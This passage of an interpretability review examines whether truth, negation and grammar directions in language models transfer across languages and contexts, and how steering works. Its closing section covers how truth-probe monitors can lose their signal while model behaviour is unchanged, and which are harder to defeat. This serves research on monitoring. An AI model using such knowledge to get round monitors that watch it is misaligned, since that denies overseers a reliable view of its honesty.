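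| Direction turned by 90° | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Direction turned further | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0% |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy for different reasons, which only AUROC distinguishes. Subtracting the language's mean activation fully corrects the errors in the second row but does not reduce those in the third.

With two languages, k and d behave like the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions, t_G and t_P, so a probe trained on English gives reversed results in the other language when d is longer than k.

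### How well the additive form fits

If activations were purely additive, every concept direction would be the same in every language. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how nearly this holds in a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a model Meta built to translate between 200 languages. He took 101 basic words, such as "water" and "dog", in 135 languages and recorded the activations in the part of the model that reads the source text. He gave the model each word alone and also within the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", with the word left in its own language.

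| Share of the variance | Word alone | In an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Language offset | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Left unexplained | 29.6% | 31.8% |

The English sentence removes most of the offset but barely changes the unexplained part. The unexplained part matters more for directions, because the offset cancels when one concept is subtracted from another within a language. For single words, the concept accounts for 44.7/(44.7 + 29.6), or about 60%, of what remains without the offset. If the unexplained parts are unrelated across languages, the same concept in two languages should have a cosine of about 0.60 after subtracting each language's mean. The average in Mathewson's measurements is 0.59.

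With one activation per word and language, the unexplained part also includes accidents such as an odd split into tokens or a poor translation. But some of it is systematic, since related concepts, unlike unrelated ones, tend to deviate in similar ways within a language. Agreement between languages was also highest for words for people and lowest for pronouns, which differ between languages in gender and politeness. Part of the interaction may therefore reflect real differences in meaning. Such differences are less likely to explain variation between languages in how a model represents the truth of "Paris is in France".

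NLLB-200 is probably a favourable case for sharing concept directions between languages because, unlike a chat model, it has to encode every source language in a form from which it can produce any other. Even in NLLB-200, about 30% of the variance is still unexplained.

### Shared features for grammar

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for representations shared between languages in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They fitted a separate probe for each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, in each language that marks it. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the middle-layer activations into features, and picked the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

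For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features. At 50% overlap, two languages with 32 features each have about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Removing features gave stronger evidence that languages share them. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The probes' accuracy therefore depends mostly on a small set of shared features, even though Llama was trained on little text in most of these languages.

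They also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, usually without changing other grammatical properties. It didn't work for every concept, and they had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language.

### Negation in four languages

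The most direct evidence that languages share a direction comes from *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026). Languages mark negation in very different ways. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, French puts "ne … pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before it. Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in this marking. For each language, they subtracted the mean activation of the affirmative sentences from that of the negated ones to get the polarity direction, which is not the same as t_P.

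They then asked six models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to translate new sentences, and added or subtracted the direction at every token of the source sentence. A trial succeeded only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the requested language and otherwise kept its content. The ranges below span models and languages. The results for single features and for further languages cover three of the models.

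| Direction used | Adds negation | Removes negation |
|---|---|---|
| The language's own | 60–99% | 75–100% |
| English, on all four languages | 48–100% | 77–99% |
| English, on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian | 86–100% | 88–99% |
| One sparse feature chosen on English | 72–99% | 57–98% |
| Random, same length | 0% | 0–8% |

Disturbing a model with random directions occasionally made it drop a "not", but never made it insert one. Subtracting the negation direction also reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not".

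Transfer was weaker for some languages and models. The French direction added negation to only 45% to 81% of Vietnamese sentences, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed negation from only 43% of English sentences. This model also had the weakest single-feature results, on Vietnamese.

High success rates can overstate how much two languages share, because the researchers multiplied each direction by 2, 4 or 6. Suppose the English and Vietnamese directions are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding four times the English direction moves the activation along the Vietnamese direction by 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the natural distance between affirmative and negated sentences. That could easily flip the polarity, even though much of the English direction is irrelevant to Vietnamese.

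The cosines, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, are a better measure of how much is shared. If each language's direction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part of its own, and all the directions are equally long, the cosine equals the shared part's fraction of the squared length. A pair of languages would then share between about half and four-fifths of the polarity direction, measured by squared length. Mathewson's figure of 0.59 for basic words falls in the same range, though it comes from a very different model.

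In the two larger Gemma models, a single coordinate inflated the cosines between negation directions in different languages. This coordinate was large in every language, had nothing to do with negation, and made up 84% to 93% of the directions' squared length. Removing it lowered the average cosine from about 0.96 to between 0.64 and 0.67, but hardly changed the steering results.

All of this evidence comes from translation, which requires the model to carry "not" from one language to another. Nguyen and colleagues leave other tasks to future work.

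### Why an earlier study found less sharing for negation

Nguyen and colleagues say that Brinkmann and colleagues found only weak sharing for negation. In the earlier paper, negative polarity is also an exception to the general agreement between Llama and Aya. Neither paper tests why their results conflict, but differences in their methods could explain it.

The most likely reason is the way Brinkmann and colleagues count features. Their measure gives equal weight to each of the 32 most influential features, although they report that a few features have most of the effect and the rest have little. Nguyen and colleagues found that one feature can be enough to control negation. If two languages share the three features that matter, but the other 29 in each language are minor and unshared, the overlap is only 3/61, or about 5%. Number or gender might score higher simply because more features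 contribute to them.

The two studies also used different kinds of sentences. Brinkmann and colleagues used ordinary text, where negated sentences differ from affirmative ones in much more than the negation, and a probe can use those other differences. They also summed the activations over all the tokens of a sentence, which may give a large influence to the negative words themselves, and these differ between languages. Nguyen and colleagues used matched pairs, which cancel most of the other differences, and read the activation at the negated verb or the end of the sentence.

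Layer depth may also matter. The earlier study examined only layer 16, while Nguyen and colleagues' best Llama feature was at layer 13. Llama was also the only model in which control over negation did not stay strong through the early and middle layers. Applying the overlap measure to the matched pairs, with each feature weighted by its effect, would show how much of the conflict is due to counting features equally.

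### Models that lean towards English

A direction shared between languages can still be biased towards one of them. Earlier work found that Llama-2's middle layers favour English words even when the text is in another language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar argued in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They also found that steering worked better with directions computed in English than with directions computed in the language of the text.

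Some of the negation results fit this. In Gemma-3-4B, the Vietnamese direction added negation to 83% of Vietnamese sentences, while the English direction did so in at least 93%. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers chose the strength separately for each direction. But if each language had its own, better-suited direction, one would expect the Vietnamese direction to work better on Vietnamese sentences.

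The "shared" component may largely be the English direction, which the directions in other languages resemble to varying degrees. In the equation, d would be small for English and larger for languages the model knows less well. An English probe would then transfer better to Hindi than a Hindi probe would to a third language.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 small, 310-million-parameter models on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers rotated each pair of models to match on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red.

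In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random seeds differed from each other. The difference was close to zero in the input token vectors and largest in the middle layers. It remained when both models had seen the same amount of English. For models trained on the same English documents, the median excess was then 0.16, compared with 0.53 when the bilingual model had seen half as much English. The same concept could move in either direction along a contrast, depending on the second language.

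Mukherjee and colleagues show that training a model on another language changes how it represents English concepts, but this is weak evidence for language-specific directions. A representation shared by both languages would have to shift English towards a compromise, as the experiment found, whereas entirely separate representations would give no obvious reason for English concepts to move. Competition for a small model's limited capacity could also move them. The study compares English across models rather than two languages within one model, and it has only one random seed for each bilingual condition. It does suggest that the general component of a concept depends on which languages the model learned.

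### Truth probes on mixed Hindi and English

Results for truth are fewer and harder to interpret. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested probes on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage in Hindi, English or Hinglish. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and fitted probes to predict this label.

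| Probe fitted on | AUROC on Hinglish |
|---|---|
| English | 0.876–0.939 |
| Hindi | 0.939–0.991 |

The Hindi probe did better in all six combinations of model and token position. Singh concludes that the signal persists when languages are mixed, and suggests that Hindi probes have an advantage because his Hinglish text keeps Hindi grammar. He made that text by using a bilingual dictionary to swap some content words in Hindi text for English ones, with a target of 40%.

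These scores probably make transfer look easier than it is. Every Hinglish question is an altered version of a Hindi question in the probe's training data, so the Hindi probe had already been trained on the same passages and facts. The labels are also uneven. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as faithful, so the probe with the highest score, 0.991, was trained on just 17 examples of faithful answers.

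For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on English and read at the end of the answer scored at most 0.811 on English, yet an English-trained probe scored 0.924 on Hinglish. A probe should not usually do better on a language it wasn't trained on. The Hinglish labels may be easier to predict, perhaps because they reflect something other than faithfulness. For instance, a correct answer written in English shares no words with a Hindi reference and would be labelled unfaithful, so a probe could score well just by detecting the language of the reply. Checking a sample of the answers by hand would show whether this happened.

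### Factual judgement in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the language of the claims. It tested eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Most of the claims are simple statements about twin cities, shared borders and official languages. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE, and the researchers scored each claim by how strongly the model's output favored TRUE.

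The average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Most of the gap came from the two smallest models. The largest drop was in Llama-3B, from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the six larger models, the average gap was about 0.02.

The gap is in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so different thresholds in each language can't explain it, although several models did heavily favour one verdict in some languages. Either the models represent truth less clearly outside English, or their output step uses that representation less well.

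To separate the two, they fitted a new probe in each language on activations from the middle and later layers. These probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in other languages. A weaker signal therefore accounts for about 0.026 of the gap, which is consistent with Haller and colleagues' finding that translation lowers the scores of even newly fitted probes. The models' own verdicts scored 0.066 lower than the probes in English and 0.086 lower in other languages, and this difference accounts for the remaining 0.021. In Arabic, a probe on Llama-3B reached 0.871, so the model's activations contained the information but the model did not use it.

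Their method, called RoSh, tries to recover that loss by making activations in other languages resemble English ones:

h′ = (h − μ_ℓ)R + μ_EN

Here μ_ℓ and μ_EN are the mean activations in language ℓ and in English, and R is the rotation that best matches each claim's activation to that of its English version. Subtracting one mean and adding the other removes the language offset, and the rotation corrects for interactions. The researchers applied this at up to three layers, at the token where the model is about to answer, and also tested the mean shift and the rotation separately.

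| Change to non-English activations | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Both | 0.853 |
| Random shift of the same size | 0.819 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Both, fitted on claims paired at random | 0.621 |

The rotation helps more than the shift, so the languages differ by more than an offset. This is the best evidence here that direction contributes to the gap. The shift also helps, even though an offset can't change how a linear probe reading the same layer ranks claims. Later layers of the model are nonlinear and can process a claim differently when its activation has an unfamiliar offset, so an offset in a middle layer can cause a ranking error at the output.

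These results don't show that the truth direction itself turns between languages. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the rotation without truth labels, to match everything about the claims, including which countries and cities they name, so it could help by correcting some other part of the activation that later layers need. In an earlier version of the work, they said that the truth direction outside English was nearly perpendicular to the direction the output step reads. They withdrew this claim after finding the same angle of about 90° in English, where the models do well.

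The missing test is to apply a truth probe fitted on English activations, unchanged, to Arabic activations from the same layer and compute its AUROC. If the AUROC came close to the Arabic probe's 0.871, the direction would be shared and the loss would arise later in the model, but if it were much lower, the direction itself would differ. The researchers have activations for the same claims in both languages, so they wouldn't need to collect more data.

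### When probes and steering disagree

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested whether directions for subject-verb agreement transfer between 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. He fitted a probe in each language to tell grammatical sentences from ones with an agreement error, then applied it to every other language. He also added each language's probe direction to the activations while the model read another language, and measured whether the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grew.

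The probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more (r = −0.66), but steering showed no reliable trend with grammatical distance. On average, a direction from another language raised the preference by 2.85 nats (units of natural-log probability) more than a random direction did, and a language's own direction raised it by 6.21.

Part of the trend in the probes may come from probes that failed. Those for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance on their own language, and these are four of the five languages that differ most from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.47. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which would weaken the correlation anyway, so Rahbar doesn't claim to know how much of the trend is real.

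The benefit of steering does not clearly fall with distance between languages. A test that treats the 17 languages as the units gives p = 0.155, though with so few languages it could miss a modest trend. Treating the 272 ordered language pairs as independent gives p = 0.0006 for a decline, but the pairs are not independent, since each language appears in 32 of them.

If the disagreement between probing and steering is real, offsets between languages could explain it. Rahbar measured transfer as accuracy, which depends on a cutoff, while steering doesn't use one. If distant languages have larger offsets but similar agreement directions, probes would fail as the languages get further apart and steering would not, as he found. Recomputing transfer as AUROC, or after subtracting each language's mean, would test this. Offsets wouldn't explain why four probes fail on their own language, where the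 offset doesn't change.

Steering may also be too easy to pass as a test of sharing. Directions from all 17 languages beat random ones on average, including the four whose probes could not detect agreement errors at all. Those directions may carry some grammatical information that the probes could not use reliably. Or almost any direction taken from real activations may affect the model more than a random one. Rahbar acknowledges this and suggests stricter controls, such as directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. Until someone runs these controls, neither successful steering between two languages nor poor probe accuracy is strong evidence about whether they share a direction.

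### Crossing language with polarity

For truth, the most informative experiment would vary language and polarity together. The claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* are all affirmative, and the statements behind t_G and t_P are all in English. With true and false statements in English and Hindi, both affirmative and negated, half the true-false difference in each condition is a sum of four vectors:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
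|---|---|---|
| English | g + t + s + u | g − t + s − u |
| Hindi | g + t − s − u | g − t − s + u |

The vector g is the same in all four conditions, t reverses with polarity, s reverses with language, and u reverses when only one of them changes. Averaging the four differences gives g, and reversing the appropriate signs before averaging gives each of the others. In an English-only study, t_G is therefore g + s, and t_P is t + u.

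If s and u are both small, the two languages share the same two-dimensional truth subspace. A large s would confirm Kretschmar's worry about English data. If s is small and u is large, the languages share a general truth direction, but the model handles negation differently in each. A probe fitted on English affirmative statements might then correctly classify Hindi affirmative statements, but invert its answers on negated statements in only one of the languages.

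Two languages are too few to show that g is general, for the same reason that two polarities are too few. The design needs many languages, with whole language families left out of training. It also needs languages that mark negation in different ways and places, so that a direction that only tracks one kind of word will fail.

Low-resource languages, which have little training text, matter most for this question and are the hardest to test. Ahmad and colleagues expect the gap in factual judgement to be largest in these languages, but none of the eight languages they studied is low-resource. A model may not have learned the facts in such a language, and a translated template may be ungrammatical, as some of the Polish claims in their data are. A better test would use statements from native speakers about facts that the model gets right in that language.

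Each language also needs its own probe, scored by AUROC on both affirmative and negated statements. If that probe fails, the failure of an English probe in that language is not evidence about whether the direction is shared. If it succeeds but the English probe ranks statements poorly, the direction differs between the two languages. If the English probe ranks them well but its cutoff is wrong, only the threshold differs.

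## Whether models act through general or context-specific directions

A probe can correctly detect a concept in every context even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce its output, because the probe only needs the direction to correlate with the concept. If the model does use the direction, pushing activations along it should change the model's behaviour.

The same direction can sometimes both detect a behavior and change it. When Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it for output in JSON, a structured data format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. They found a direction that separated wrapped from unwrapped output and, when added in late layers, removed the markers every time. However, adding the difference-of-means direction that detects invented entities well made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

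In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 3-million-parameter model. They trained it to reach a target number by combining six given numbers, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. Near the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. They then steered attention heads with probe directions, differences of means, and vectors optimized to make correct answers more likely. In the best cases, steering corrected five of 256 answers and made three or four correct answers wrong.

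The model may still use the signal despite that failure, because making it represent a dead end as promising doesn't supply a better move and might keep it on that path longer. A more informative test is whether pushing the representation towards "dead end" makes the model backtrack more. Steering did affect backtracking, but Nwadike and colleagues found no consistent sign of better reasoning.

### The effect of a small push

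Shafran and Geva worked out what determines whether a push promotes a concept. Let z be the model's output scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and let p be the probabilities computed from them. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is then r·p.

A small push v to the activation changes the output scores by

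Δz ≈ Jv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each output score changes with each number in the activation. It depends on the activation, so it differs between contexts. The probability of token *i* then changes by

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m)

where m is the average of all the score changes, weighted by p. A token becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, again weighted by p. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

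r·Δp ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how unevenly the push changes the output scores, since raising every score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability, so it doesn't depend on the push. It is highest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero when the concept is impossible or certain. Alignment measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

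Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "green", "blue" and "red", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the concept is green. Responsiveness is then √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The table shows four possible pushes.

| Score changes (green, blue, red) | Capacity | Alignment | Effect on the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | +0.16 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
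| (1, 3, 0) | 1.3 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The effects are rates of change, so they are accurate for small pushes. For example, a tenth of the first push would raise the probability by about 0.016. A direction can raise a concept's score and still make the concept less likely. All four pushes raise the score of "green" by the same amount, but the third makes "green" less likely because it raises the score of "blue" by more.

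### What limits steering in real models

Shafran and Geva measured these factors in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. They had another model complete openings like "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. They counted a token as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's completions but never in the neutral ones.

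In any one context, the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva built a matrix whose eigenvalues λ measure sensitivity along perpendicular directions, and computed

effective number of directions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

This number equals 30 if the output is equally sensitive to 30 directions and insensitive to the rest. Its median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of an activation's dimensions. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 38% more. So a probe can easily give weight to parts of the activation that hardly affect the output.

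Context also limits which words a push can promote. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary, which still leaves more than 3,000 tokens. Random pushes showed the same pattern, so the limit comes mostly from the context rather than the direction.

The best direction for promoting a concept also varied between contexts. It kept at most 40% of its alignment in another text, and less than 10% in early layers. This is strong evidence against a single best direction, but the directions could still share a general component. As with the directions for different tasks, an average over many texts could align better with each text than a direction from any one of them. If all contexts were sensitive to the same pushes and any two best directions had an alignment of 0.4, the average would have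 an alignment of about 0.63 with each.

The token lists may also exaggerate the variation. An ordinary word can end up on a concept's list just because it was missing from a few hundred neutral sentences. In neutral text, such words may be the most likely ones on the list, and which of them are likely will vary from text to text. Repeating the comparison with hand-picked lists would show how much this matters.

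Shafran and Geva tested how the factors combine by steering the models on 16,000 passages of web text, using one fixed difference-of-means direction per concept. The effect was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. In the bottom quarter for alignment, steering toward a concept made it less likely on average. The formula guarantees this reversal when alignment is negative and the push is small. The experiment showed that negative alignment is common enough to dominate the bottom quarter, and that the prediction holds for pushes of the size used in steering.

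The same direction can also work much better at one token than at another. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last token had the highest capacity, but the direction for green had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The direction's predicted effect on the final answer was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last token, seven tokens later. In longer generations, steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect scored 44% better on average than steering a random quarter. The score combined the text's fluency with how clearly it expressed the concept.

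### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva then built "causal probes", which can use only directions that affect the output. For each concept, they averaged the sensitivity matrices over many texts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions, and fitted a linear probe within that subspace.

| Model | Median improvement in steering over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
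| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so an ordinary probe gets a little of its accuracy from parts of the activation that barely affect the output.

This result also counts against the strongest claims about context dependence. The 128 directions come from an average over texts, and each causal probe is one fixed direction used in every text. If the useful directions in different texts had nothing in common, restricting a probe to these 128 would not help. However, causal probes often did no better than a difference of means, so much of the gain may come from undoing the tilt that makes ordinary probes classify well.

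### Cones of truth directions

Several different directions might also steer the same concept within a single context. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced concept cones to study this for refusals. A cone contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero

of *k* perpendicular vectors of length 1, apart from the zero vector. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular axes. Every direction in the cone should control the behaviour. The study found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

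Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to truth. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, animals and chemical symbols, and adjusted the vectors to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- Adding a vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes".
- Removing the component along the vector from the activations for a true statement should make it answer "No".
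- Removing that component should barely change the first 30 tokens of its response to unrelated instructions.

They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often removing one turned a truthful answer into an untruthful one. The table gives the average percentages.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
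| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The larger models seem to have truth cones of five dimensions, while the smallest Gemma supports only two. To check for side effects, Yu and colleagues measured how much removing the directions changed the output probabilities on 200 unrelated instructions. The average divergence was 0.026 to 0.045 in the four models they list, below their limit of 0.1. They found no meaningful cone for sentiment and no valid direction for toxicity.

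High success rates on sampled directions don't show that each of the five perpendicular directions works on its own. The researchers drew each λ from a uniform distribution, which makes directions near the middle of the cone more likely. In five dimensions, a typical sample has a cosine of about 0.87 with the central direction, where all the λ are equal. Ablating a typical sample therefore removes about 0.87², or 75%, of the activation's component along the central direction. A model that used only the central direction could produce much of this result. Reporting the success rate for each axis separately would show whether each one works alone.

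The side-effect checks also don't show that the directions represent truth. A direction for saying "Yes" would satisfy the first two losses, and it might satisfy the third because most instructions don't call for a yes or a no. When Yu and colleagues allowed any output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the direction isn't tied to one English word. It could still represent agreement in general. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish truth from agreement, because the truthful answer for a true statement would then be "No".

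The cosines are firmer evidence that quite different directions can steer the same answers. In Gemma-2-9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference-of-means direction, which also steers well. The other axes had cosines of around 10⁻⁹ with that direction, far closer to zero than chance would produce. These values must therefore come from the fitting procedure, and they are not evidence that truth has extra dimensions in the model.

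### Regions instead of global directions

A cone still consists of directions meant to work everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space of activations into many regions and give each one its own directions. They describe an activation in region *k* as

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions along which activations there vary most, and z gives the position along them. They fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The fitting used no concept labels.

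Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad, such as one for film genres. A larger concept like emotion covers several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three.

Shafran and colleagues used two benchmarks to test which parts of this description affect the model's answers. In both, a method must find the part of the activation that holds some variable and change the model's answer by editing only that part. They used labelled examples to select the relevant centres and local directions. The table gives accuracy in Gemma-2-2B.

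| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Region centres only | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

For the three facts about places, knowing which region an activation lies in is enough. The position of the right option also depends on where the activation lies within that region. A single global direction describes variables like the facts about places poorly, because the step from one region to another depends on where both regions are.

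The team's steering method has the same property. It moves an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ

This method adds α(μₖ − h) to the activation h, so the steering direction depends on h. It outperformed both sparse-autoencoder features and difference-of-means directions in most settings, but prompting and a supervised steering method did better still. A large α overwrites much of the original activation, so some of the gain could come from replacing the context rather than adapting to it.

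Local regions are a useful alternative description, but they don't rule out global directions. A truth direction that worked everywhere could be among the ten directions of every region or missing from all of them, because the fit favours directions with large variation, whatever their effect on the output. Shafran and colleagues didn't study truth. Fitting a truth direction separately in each region and testing it in distant ones would show whether truth is local.

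### A summary or a shared signal

A direction can be used to detect truth in many contexts even though steering with it works better in some than in others. The direction may be a sum of several narrower directions, as Ying and colleagues suggested, with the model using only the narrower ones. Or the model may use the general direction everywhere, with later layers treating it differently depending on the context.

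The best evidence that models use some general directions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic. They averaged Jacobians over 1,000 prompts, which keeps effects that are consistent across prompts and cancels many that aren't. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. Many more parts of the network are set up to read from and write to these directions than to the other directions the researchers tested. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The method covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its results are noisy in the first third of the layers. Because it selects for consistent effects, it also can't show how many of the directions a model uses are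 general.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define a quantity that measures this consistency:

context coherence = length of the average response / average length of the responses

A response is the change in the final layer caused by a push along a direction. If the response is (2, 0) in two contexts, coherence is 1. If it is (2, 0) in one and (0, 2) in the other, coherence is about 0.71. If the responses are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), coherence is zero, although the push has an equally large effect in both contexts. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that how much activations vary along a direction gives no information about its average effect. They tested the theory on small artificial models, not on truth directions.

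Low coherence doesn't by itself favour the summary account. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of telling a model that it is "opposite day", which changes how it should process everything that follows. A model could use the same truth direction with or without this instruction, and reverse its answer in later layers when the instruction is present. Schouten and colleagues' premise experiment fits this, since the same intervention made some hypotheses less likely and others more likely, as the logic required.

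Other steering results are mixed. Steering with the English negation direction worked in several languages, which supports a shared signal. But in Ying and colleagues' experiment, narrower truth directions helped slightly, while the general one was slightly harmful. Neither experiment tested whether steering along the same direction has opposite effects when the instructions require opposite answers.

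### An experiment that would separate them

The swap proposed earlier for testing whether a model uses a general component would also distinguish between these two accounts, if the contexts call for different answers, as an honest prompt and a prompt to lie do. Researchers would replace only the general component of a false statement's activation with the one from a true statement. In a second run, they would keep that component and replace everything else.

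| Part replaced | If the direction is a summary | If the model uses the direction |
|---|---|---|
| General component, honest prompt | Small move towards "True" | Answer becomes "True" |
| General component, prompt to lie | Small move towards "False" | Answer becomes "False" |
| Everything else, either prompt | Most of the full change | Little change |

The first two rows can be made more precise. Suppose that seven contexts each use their own direction, that these directions are equally long and perpendicular to one another, and that the general direction is their average. Replacing only the component along the general direction then changes the activation along the direction the model uses by one-seventh as much as replacing the whole activation does. If the model uses only the general direction, the two replacements produce the same change along it. A result in between would mean that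 both general and context-specific components contribute.

The experiment needs a layer where replacing the whole activation changes the answer. Otherwise the model may be getting the truth value from other tokens, and a failed replacement wouldn't show whether the model uses the direction. Replacing a random direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction would show how much change to expect from any edit of that size.

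### Consequences for monitoring and steering

A summary direction can still make a good monitor in contexts like those used to fit it, but its readout can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. When Galeone and colleagues removed the component along one of their detecting directions, a monitor reading that direction would have lost its signal, yet the model's prediction for an invented country barely changed. A monitor is harder to defeat by accident if it reads a direction the model relies on, because removing the signal would also change what the model does. The 3-point loss in detection suggests that a monitor restricted to sensitive directions would detect almost as well, although nobody has shown that this restriction makes truth probes transfer better.

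On the summary account, steering should work better with directions fitted to the task, because a general push is spread over components that mostly don't apply. If the model uses a general direction, one vector could be enough, but its effect would depend on the instructions. Pushing towards "true" would make an honest model say "True" and a model told to lie say "False". The push wouldn't supply a fact the model doesn't know in either case, so it could make a wrong answer more confident without correcting it.
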